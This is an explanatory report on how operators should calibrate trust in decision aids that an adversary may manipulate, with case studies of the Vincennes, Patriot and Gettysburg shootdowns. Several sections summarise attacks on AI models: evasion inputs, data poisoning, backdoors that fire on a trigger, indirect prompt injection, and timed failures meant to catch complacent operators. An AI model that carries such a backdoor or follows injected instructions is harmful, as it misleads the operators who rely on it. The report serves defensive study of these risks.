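# How far operators should trust decision aids that an adversary may have manipulated

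## What is calibrated trust, and what changes when someone may be manipulating the aid?

A decision aid is a system that classifies, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include the ground-proximity warning in a cockpit and software that marks possible tumours on a scan. The operator is the person who acts on the advice or overrides it.

An air defence operator may have only seconds to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft that a console has labelled hostile. Waiting may let a hostile aircraft reach its target, but if the label is wrong, firing may kill the people on board, as happened in shootdowns that automation researchers still debate. The operator has no time to investigate why the aid gave that label and so relies on a general sense of how far to trust it.

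That sense usually comes from experience with accidental errors, such as a sensor that drifts or a classifier that misidentifies an unfamiliar type of aircraft. Manipulation is deliberate interference with an aid's inputs, model or outputs to change what the operator does. An operator who suspects it still has to decide how much weight to give the advice, most of which is probably sound. Discounting the advice too little lets the attacker steer the decision, while discounting it too much means losing the use of a working aid, which may be what the attacker wanted.

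Two research communities work on parts of this problem but have little contact. Human-factors researchers study how people use imperfect automation, mostly without considering an attacker, while security researchers mostly study attacks on models without including the people who use them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened a curated list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. They found nine that engaged meaningfully with the human side. They relied mostly on keyword and similarity filters, which probably missed some papers, but even ten times as many would be only about 1 per cent of the list.

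### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definitions come from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of older automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, possibly a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For a decision aid, this means the operator's belief that the aid will be right. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's advice.

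Operators' trust in an aid can easily differ from their reliance on it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may doubt a warning but follow it because checking would take too long. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation among the factors that affect behaviour independently of trust. So a questionnaire about trust and a log of accepted and overridden advice measure different things, and an experiment can't use one as a substitute for the other.

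Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Overtrust goes beyond the aid's capability and distrust falls short of it. If an aid is right nine times in ten, an operator who expects about that is calibrated, and one who never thinks to check it is not. An average of this kind can hide a lot, though, and Lee and See add some finer properties that turn out to matter more under attack:

- Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in what the aid can do produces only a small drop in trust.
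- Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the whole system. An operator with low functional specificity who learns that the identification module is compromised may also stop believing the radar track, which is fine.
- Temporal specificity is whether trust follows changes from moment to moment or only over the long run.

Calibrated trust must match the aid's reliability in the current situation, because an aid that is 90 per cent reliable over a year can be close to useless during the hour when someone is attacking it.

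The standard terms for failures in how people use automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. A third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how people will then perform. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The extreme form of disuse is blanket rejection, where the operator ignores or switches off the whole aid, including the parts that still work.

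Misuse takes two forms. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, separate errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. An attacker can try to cause the first by suppressing a warning, or the second by producing a false one.

These definitions date from the age of autopilots and process controllers, but researchers still build on them. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a recent paper on AI agents in time-pressured work, starts from both. The definitions leave open how an operator could know how reliable the aid is while someone is working to misrepresent its reliability.

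### False alarms, misses and rare threats

Even with no attacker, an operator can easily misjudge how much to trust a warning. The aid can warn of a threat that isn't there (a false alarm) or fail to warn of a real one (a miss). How often each happens depends on the aid and on the base rate, which is how likely a threat is before the aid gives any advice.

Suppose an air-defence aid assesses 10,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 90 per cent of the hostile ones and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented for illustration.

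| | Threat is real | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid warns** | Correct warning: 9 | False alarm: 100 |
| **Aid gives no warning** | Miss: 1 | Correct silence: 9,890 |

Only 9 of this aid's 109 warnings are real, or about one in twelve, even though its error rates are good. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise pointed out that because car collisions are rare, the chance that a given alarm signals a real one can be quite low even when the system is sensitive and seldom gives a false alarm.

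Designers can reduce misses by lowering the alarm threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead to disuse, and that these alarms often occur because nobody considered the base rate of the condition being detected when setting the threshold. An operator who has heard a hundred false alarms has correctly learned that the aid's warnings are often false, but may then ignore a real one.

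The bottom row of the table shows that only one of the 9,891 aircraft that drew no warning was hostile. An operator therefore has excellent grounds for trusting the aid when it gives no warning, and far better grounds than when it gives one. An adversary who can suppress a single warning can exploit that trust to get a hostile aircraft past the operator.

### Where manipulation can enter

An attacker can falsify what goes into the aid, corrupt the model inside it, or alter what comes out before the operator sees it.

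The crudest way to falsify an input is spoofing, which means sending false signals that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. It works even on aids that don't use machine learning. If the aid uses a trained model, an attacker can also modify an input at the time of use so that the model misclassifies it, often while a person looking at the same input notices nothing odd. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of standard terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this evasion. Researchers have done this to a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the sign. An attacker who doesn't know how the model works, but can submit inputs and see the answers, can often find a successful alteration in fewer than 1,000 tries.

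One case in the taxonomy involved a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed the cases it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, and used none of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the model's training data (data poisoning) or its parameters (model poisoning), perhaps through a supplier. For an operator, the important difference between attacks is how widely the damage spreads. Availability poisoning degrades the model on nearly everything, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the answer on a few chosen cases. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that carries a particular trigger pattern,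 and the attacker decides when the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attacks on intrusion detectors in industrial plants. Plant owners often retrain these detectors on data from daily operation. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to accept them, so that the real attack later raises no alarm.

Aids built on language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while preparing its answer.

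The NIST taxonomy mostly does not cover outputs altered after the model produces them, because it leaves attacks on the platform that runs an AI system to traditional cybersecurity. But an operator cannot tell from the screen whether an attacker caused the model to produce a wrong result or changed a correct one before it was displayed.

The best-documented case of a false display is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and that analysts studied from 2010 onwards. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, described its goal as reprogramming industrial controllers and hiding the changes from operators. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the more elaborate of its two attack routines, which aimed to damage centrifuges by raising their internal gas pressure. The code infected the controllers of the plant's protection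 system, each of which managed valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges, and cut the legitimate control program off from its electrical inputs and outputs. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before the attack and replayed them in a loop during it. The legitimate program kept running on the recorded values, which also fed the control-room screens and any automatic alarms that used the same data.

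Stuxnet falsified the inputs to a program, and the screens were false as a result. No AI was involved, but the same problem can arise with an AI aid. The alarms at Natanz seemed to provide an independent check on the screens, but both took their data from the same compromised controller. An independent check is evidence from a source that the suspected attacker could not have altered by the same means. At Natanz, that would have required something like a pressure gauge with no connection to the controller.

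The operators also had an innocent explanation, because the centrifuges were of an obsolete and fragile design. Langner points out that dots marking isolated machines were a normal sight on the plant's displays. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put ordinary failures at up to 10 per cent a year. The institute dates a major problem affecting at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) to the winter of 2009–10, but outsiders cannot say for certain how much of the damage Stuxnet did. Langner accepts that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. This uncertainty shows how operators can mistake sabotage for ordinary failure when breakdowns are common.

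### Why an adversary differs from a fault

Lee and See sort the evidence people use to decide whether to trust a machine into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Under purpose they include a question from older research on persuasion, whether the source has a motive to lie. That question hardly arises with ordinary automation, but it matters again when someone may be manipulating the aid, because an adversary may control part of the output even if the designers meant well. Trust that rests on only one kind of evidence tends to be fragile, and most operators know an aid mainly by its track record.

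A track record is good evidence about faults. If an aid's true error rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of it getting 1,000 test cases right in a row would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 per cent. A tester who sees such a run can reasonably conclude that the error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, provided future cases resemble the test cases. That condition can fail without an adversary, as when a new type of aircraft enters service, but such failures are not aimed at the cases the operator most needs to get right.

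An attacker can deliberately make an aid's record a poor guide to its future errors. If the model contains a backdoor and the trigger was not among the test cases, then 1,000 correct answers, or even a million, put no limit on the error rate when the trigger appears. Manipulation can also go unnoticed in the record without a backdoor. In the example of the 10 hostile aircraft, suppose an attacker hides one that the aid would otherwise have caught, so that misses rise from one to two. An aid that nobody had manipulated, with a 90 per cent detection rate, would miss two or more out of ten about a quarter of the time, so someone reading the log would have no reason to suspect an attack.

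An attacker can make this worse by choosing when the aid fails. Random errors fall mostly on routine cases, since most cases are routine, but an attacker can save the error for the raid or landing where it does the most harm, and can wait until the operator has stopped checking. Fan and colleagues argue that people check less after an aid has been accurate for a while, which can let a large error through. They tested attack timing in a simulation, so their results can't establish how strongly real operators behave this way.

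Agreement between sensors is also weaker evidence when someone may be manipulating them. If two sensors fail independently, each 1 per cent of the time, they fail together once in 10,000 cases, so an operator who sees them agree can be fairly confident. That calculation doesn't hold if an adversary attacks both, because the failures are no longer independent. The evidence on AI models that combine several kinds of data is mixed. Vassilev and colleagues cite some papers in which the combination gave some resistance to attack, and others in which researchers defeated such models by attacking every kind of data at once.

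Finally, an attacker, unlike a fault, can react to the operator. An attacker who sees crews cross-checking one display can move to another. People who build defences for models have competed for years with people who break them, and the breakers have mostly won. The NIST taxonomy reports one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented 13 defences. Operators should not rely on the aid to warn them when it is under attack.

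A good record is still useful. It is evidence that the aid rarely fails on its own, and on most days most aids are not under attack. Attackers also need access, and a physical alteration has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. But a good record is weaker evidence about the next piece of advice than it would be if only faults were possible. How much weaker depends on how likely an attack is and what the attacker could do with it.

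### Suspicion and low trust

Suspecting an attack is different from having low trust in an aid. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines suspicion as the combination of uncertainty, extra mental work (such as thinking up other explanations for what looks wrong) and the perception that someone may mean harm. Low trust requires none of these. A pilot who knows that a certain sensor ices up has little trust in it, but is quite sure of the reason and blames nobody. A suspicious operator has suspended judgement and is still looking for evidence. According to Bobko and colleagues, the two states still affect each other, since trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it.

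*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation*, a report for the US Air Force by Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017), includes a questionnaire that grew out of this work and separates suspicion from paranoia. In one item, people imagine that their computer has started running slowly. Carrying on regardless counts as trust. Thinking of possible reasons, or worrying that someone is hacking in, counts towards suspicion. Being certain that something is very wrong and shutting the machine down at once counts as paranoia. The scoring treats this last response, which is close to blanket rejection, as a different kind of failure because the person has stopped weighing the possibilities.

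The same report describes an experiment on what makes people suspicious of an aid. The researchers had 261 students choose routes for a simulated military convoy with the help of an automated adviser, and told all of them that enemy agents might have hacked it. The adviser always recommended the best of three routes to some students, always the worst to others, and a mixture to the rest. Suspicion was highest when the advice was consistently bad and second highest when it was mixed. The researchers had expected the mixture to arouse the most suspicion because it leaves people most uncertain. Suspicion also tended to fall as the researchers increased mental load with a 15-second limit on each choice and a fuel calculation to do by hand.

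The effects were small. Advice quality accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in suspicion, and mental load for about 3 per cent. The participants were students, and all of them heard the warning about hacking, so the experiment cannot show what effect the warning had. They also learned after each choice how good their route had been, while air-defence crews usually get no such feedback. Still, the direction of both results is discouraging. If suspicion follows visibly bad advice, an attacker who leaves the aid accurate until the decisive moment will arouse very little suspicion. An operator with seconds to decide is also under the kind of load that made the students less suspicious.

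## What do the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns show?

The US cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. People usually cite these shootdowns when they argue about trusting machines, but no evidence shows that anyone manipulated the decision aids involved. The known causes include a stray signal, radar interference, broken equipment and poor training. The cases show how crews treat advice when they have a few minutes or less and believe an attack is coming, which is when an attacker would most want to mislead them. They can't show how crews respond to an aid that an enemy has corrupted.

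These shootdowns are also a biased sample. Military investigators write long reports about aircraft that crews shot down by mistake and far less about the times a crew correctly held fire, so nobody can use them to estimate how often operators get such decisions right.

### Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The team had the crew's testimony and the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's system of radar, computers and displays for tracking aircraft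 and guiding weapons, so it could compare what the crew reported with what the system recorded at the same moment.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian and a military airfield. The year before, Iraq had attacked the US frigate *Stark* by mistake, and commanders had since received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Local orders also required ships to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so Flight 655 carried that label before anyone knew anything about it.

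To identify an aircraft, a ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, and Flight 655 did so throughout, with code 6760.

The first mistake happened at the identification supervisor's console. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and used a separate unit to read transponder replies. That unit picked up replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the selected aircraft moved. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds, and it flew towards the ship while the unit was still reading replies from around Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the ship's query, and that the supervisor attached its reply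 to the airliner. The reply was Mode II, code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit. Several others thought they had also heard the ship's signals intelligence team report an F-14, but the team denied doing so. Another operator then tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen. Anyone who looked up saw a colleague's guess displayed alongside the radar data, with nothing to mark it as a guess. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the report that entering the label had formed a "positive, authoritative identification".

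The aircraft remained labeled an F-14 even though the Mode II reply appeared only once, or possibly twice, and the main Aegis system never recorded one for it. The tactical information coordinator, who relayed reports about aircraft to the captain's team, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. One officer jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The identification supervisor had checked the airline schedule, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure.

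| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | Reported the military code and tagged the aircraft as an F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | Told the regional commander that an F-14 was closing and that the ship meant to fire at 20 miles |
| 0652 | 20 | About 10,000 | Captain held fire and warnings continued |
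| 0653 | 15 | About 11,000 | Reports of a descent began soon afterwards |
| 0654:05 | About 12 | About 12,400 | Captain turned the firing key |
| 0654:43 | 8 | 13,500 | First missile hit |

The second mistake was about altitude. The aircraft climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was losing height. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on as fact without checking the altitude read-out on the console directly in front of him. He said of the men who made the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was watching the gunboats on his own display and relied on the adviser.

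Nobody has fully explained the false reports. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that a person who is already sure an attack is under way may reject figures that don't fit. They arrived after the hearing had closed and did not question witnesses there, so this is an informed interpretation. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two figures on his console.

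Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes show the aircraft passing through that height only about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. The ship did not record the internal circuit that carried the crew's reports, so the evidence about who reported a descent, and when, is mostly testimony.

### Suspicion on board Vincennes

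Although nobody had tampered with the aid, the crew and their superiors considered deception. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement that a missing military code would have meant little, because an attacker might use a Mode III code, or none, as camouflage. An attacker might also fly along an airline corridor to confuse the target. The captain knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off, so the lack of radar emissions did not reassure him either.

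Each of these arguments is reasonable on its own, but together they meant that almost nothing an innocent airliner normally does could count in its favour. Crowe wrote that the captain had every right to suspect the aircraft until somebody proved otherwise, and added, "The proof never came." It is hard to see what proof the airliner could have given, apart from answering the radio or turning away. Its pilot was probably busy with the departure and not listening to the distress frequency, and the ship addressed some of its warnings on the military frequency to an "Iranian F-14".

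The *Vincennes* crew did not apply the same scepticism to the alarming evidence. An enemy can fake a reassuring code, but a military code can also appear by accident, as this one probably did. An operator who discounts only the reassuring signs still gives full weight to the alarming ones and to the aircraft's initial label, which on *Vincennes* was "assumed enemy".

Altitude would have been a better test. For the first few minutes the altitude on the consoles came from the airliner's own transponder, but from about 0650 the ship's radar measured it directly. A false transponder reply could not have changed the radar reading, and both sources recorded a climb. The climb did not prove that the aircraft was harmless, and Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack within the remaining distance. But the crew treated a descent as a sign of attack, so by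 their own reasoning a climb should have been at least weak evidence against one.

### Overtrust or bad design?

The Vincennes crew gave far too much weight to one reading from one unit, then disregarded better data from the main system, Aegis. The US Department of Defense investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis for all his tactical information. Overtrust is therefore a poor description of the error. In Lee and See's terms, it was a failure of functional specificity, because the crew did not distinguish the one unreliable reading from the parts of the system that deserved trust.

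Much of the trust involved was in people. The captain did not normally use the altitude read-out, because he considered his operators better trained to read it. His adviser testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew and thought reliable. Someone who relies on spoken reports receives the aid's data only after colleagues have interpreted it, and can't tell which parts came from the screen and which from the speaker's expectations.

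One reply is that the equipment made the errors more likely. There is good evidence for this in the case of the transponder code. The reading unit stayed fixed on the airport while the symbol on the console moved away from it, and the operator had to remember to correct the mismatch by hand during a gun battle. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to find it on a smaller read-out that listed about ten other items. In his endorsement in the US Department of Defense report, Crowe maintained that Aegis had performed as designed and noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. But he also called for more "human engineering" of the displays, including a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

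The numbering of aircraft may also have confused the crew. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the two ships' linked computers kept that number. About three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on *Vincennes* who was still using the old number could have called up the wrong aircraft, and the tapes show that one operator did select 4474 for five seconds at 0652. The investigators rejected a track mix-up because the computers never gave two aircraft the airliner's new number at once. That addresses a computer fault, but an operator could still have used the old number. There is no direct evidence that such a slip produced the reports of a descent.

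The tapes also record the crew struggling with the controls. In the last two minutes, one operator pressed the button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, because the officer coordinating air defence had not completed the authorisation. That officer, who was new to the position, kept pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon. These problems left the crew little attention for checking each other's figures.

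The system's design explains the false code better than it explains the false reports of a descent. The adviser could have seen the correct altitude by looking down. Crist criticised him for not doing so and thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought neither the code nor the altitude was decisive, because the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" without either report and was still flying straight at a ship that was already in a fight.

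Comparing *Vincennes* with *Sides* is a rough test of Crowe's view. The crew of *Sides* also recorded the aircraft climbing with a Mode III code. Two of them thought it was a commercial flight and said they had told an officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of *Sides* judged the aircraft no threat, partly because of the lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and past experience. But unlike the captain of *Vincennes*, he was not exchanging fire with gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards him. A trained officer could therefore read similar data correctly that morning, but the comparison does not show whether he would have done so on *Vincennes*.

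### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot cases look much more like overtrust. Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of why Patriot operators had failed in 2003. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere, which is more crowded and where objects are easier to confuse. Hawley calls the software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

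In the first incident, Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and would have been aimed at the battery. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules then allowed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it was tracking. The developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the operators trusted the system too much largely because their training had not warned them about it.

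After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could then track and classify targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

The second incident happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the expected target. According to Hawley, it found a US Navy F/A-18 there instead of a missile, and the interceptor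 destroyed the aircraft.

Hawley's earlier report says only that this F/A-18 was misclassified as a ballistic missile. The later, more specific account describes a different error. In that account, the crew had a track that matched no real object, rather than a real aircraft with the wrong label. They also had an order whose effect depended on a setting that the director either did not know about or had forgotten. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

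An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and blamed hindsight. He argues that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. He quotes a description of the Patriot community's culture as emphasising "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Official boards criticised the training for consisting of rote drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. The general who commissioned Hawley's study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation".

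Hawley has a stake in this question, because he warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode and it ignored him. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a similar assessment. In extracts that Hawley reproduces, the board recommended in 2004 that Patriot move towards keeping a person in control of engagements, and that crews train on confusing scenarios containing surprises.

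US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the campaign. Nine were ballistic missiles, all engaged successfully, and two were the friendly aircraft in which the three airmen died. The Army considered this 18 per cent share unacceptable, but with so few engagements, the data are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 50 per cent. The figure is also a share of the targets Patriot engaged, not of the friendly flights it could have fired at, which outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. An operator could therefore have watched the system handle many aircraft correctly and still have had poor grounds for believing its next missile warning.

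Overtrust doesn't fully explain the F/A-18 case either. After the first loss, commanders trusted Patriot less, but they left the automatic mode on and added a step outside it. As a result, an ordinary order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. The safeguard would have worked only if everyone in the chain of command had known how the added step interacted with the automatic mode.

### The loss of firing authority

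After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission.

This was close to blanket rejection, although the decision came from commanders above the operators. By then Patriot had successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles. The decision did no harm only because, as Hawley notes, there were luckily no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The episode shows that two mistaken engagements were enough to take a working defence out of action, but it can't show how many deaths such overcorrection can cause. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

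The Air Force had a case for switching Patriot off. A narrower rule against firing at suspected anti-radiation missiles could have addressed the kind of error that destroyed the Tornado, but not the false ballistic missile track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown. The fault had now affected ballistic missile defense, the function the Air Force would most have wanted to keep, and nobody could be sure during the war how often the interference would recur. Because friendly aircraft were constantly overhead and Iraqi missiles were only occasional, switching the system off may have been the safer choice for the remaining weeks. It would have been a much worse choice against an enemy with missiles left to fire.

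The *Vincennes* shootdown followed a correction in the opposite direction. After the attack on *Stark*, commanders told ships' captains that they did not have to absorb the first shot, and investigators listed that attack among the influences on the decision to fire on Flight 655. In both cases, correcting for one kind of error made the opposite error more likely.

### Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as *Vincennes*, was in a carrier group fighting off missiles launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. It shot down an F/A-18F from its own group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second jet. Nobody died.

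The Navy published its investigation a year later. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, summarised its findings as a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, including equipment for identifying friendly aircraft that the people on watch did not know was faulty. The investigation also held the captain responsible for the decision to fire, whereas the 1988 *Vincennes* inquiry found that that ship's captain had acted prudently on the information he had.

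An unnoticed failure of this kind is dangerous because crews often treat a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft isn't friendly. When the equipment works, nearly every friendly aircraft answers a query, so one that doesn't is probably not friendly. When the equipment has failed, no aircraft answers and a missing reply carries no information, but the screen may look the same. Crews can fall back on flight plans, radio calls or the carrier's own records of which jets are due to return, but they have no reason to do so unless they know about the fault.

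The Navy's shorter public account emphasizes human failures. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. These findings fit with those about the equipment, since one of the few ways to notice that a display is missing something is to have colleagues who know the plan for the evening's flights. The lack of forceful backup also recalls the officer on *Vincennes* who suggested once that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, got a raised hand in reply and had no visible effect on the decision.

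*Gettysburg* is the closest of these cases to a manipulated aid, because a source of information had stopped working without its users being warned. A jammer could deliberately cause the same unannounced loss of information. But the fault was in the ship's own equipment and maintainers could in principle have found it beforehand, whereas an attacker could wait until just before a raid to interfere.

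### The friendly-fire losses of 2026

Friendly fire has brought down four more US jets during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. There is still no public account of what any decision aid displayed in either set of losses.

Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning, local time, on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and said the cause was under investigation. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on three unnamed people, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three, but could not confirm it. Many people had at first assumed that a ground battery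 was responsible, but if the report is right, the incident may have little to do with a system like Patriot.

In June, Iranian state television interviewed men who said they had flown two old F-5 jets into Kuwait to attack a US Army camp. They claimed that their intrusion had caused the confusion behind the friendly fire shootdowns there (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, and no published investigation has supported the claim. Even if it is true, flying real aircraft into defended airspace does not manipulate a decision aid, although it could make an operator's job harder in a similar way.

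The fourth jet, an F-16, went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December, and its pilot ejected safely. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quoted Central Command's preliminary assessment that another US aircraft had targeted it by mistake, and noted that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. According to The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026), an unnamed US official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it. The loss is evidence that such mistakes continue, but the full investigation is still under way, and it is not yet known whether the crew trusted an aid too much or too little.

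### The cases compared

| Case | What the aid indicated | What was true | What the crew believed | Which error followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, plus one stray military code on a separate unit | An airliner was climbing on its normal route | An F-14 was descending to attack | They relied on the stray code, disregarded sound altitude data and fired |
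| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | A British jet was approaching | The classification was right | They followed wrong advice and fired |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | There was no missile, and a US jet was nearby | A missile was coming, and readying the launchers would not fire them | They accepted a false track and triggered an automatic launch |
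| Patriot after the second loss | Threat warnings in general | The system had engaged nine real missiles but could also misfire | Commanders judged it too dangerous to fire without permission | They withdrew its authority to fire, including against real threats |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | No reliable identification of friendly aircraft | US jets were flying nearby | The jet was a threat, and the identification equipment was working | They did not allow for the fault and fired |

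In all four shootdowns the crew fired on something that was not a threat, but no general rule to trust the machine more or less would have suited every case. Advice to trust warnings less would have been good for the crew that shot down the Tornado. On *Vincennes*, a general rule to distrust the machine would have given the crew another reason to ignore the altitude figures, which were the best evidence they had. Advice to trust Aegis more might have saved the airliner, but Patriot crews had already received roughly the same advice about their own system.

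The crews needed to know which piece of information was doubtful, and how doubtful. The identification supervisor on *Vincennes* needed to know that his reading might belong to another aircraft. Patriot crews needed test results that the Army already had, and the watch on *Gettysburg* needed a fault report. In each case, someone could in principle have warned the crew in advance, because the weakness was in the equipment and would have remained until someone dealt with it.

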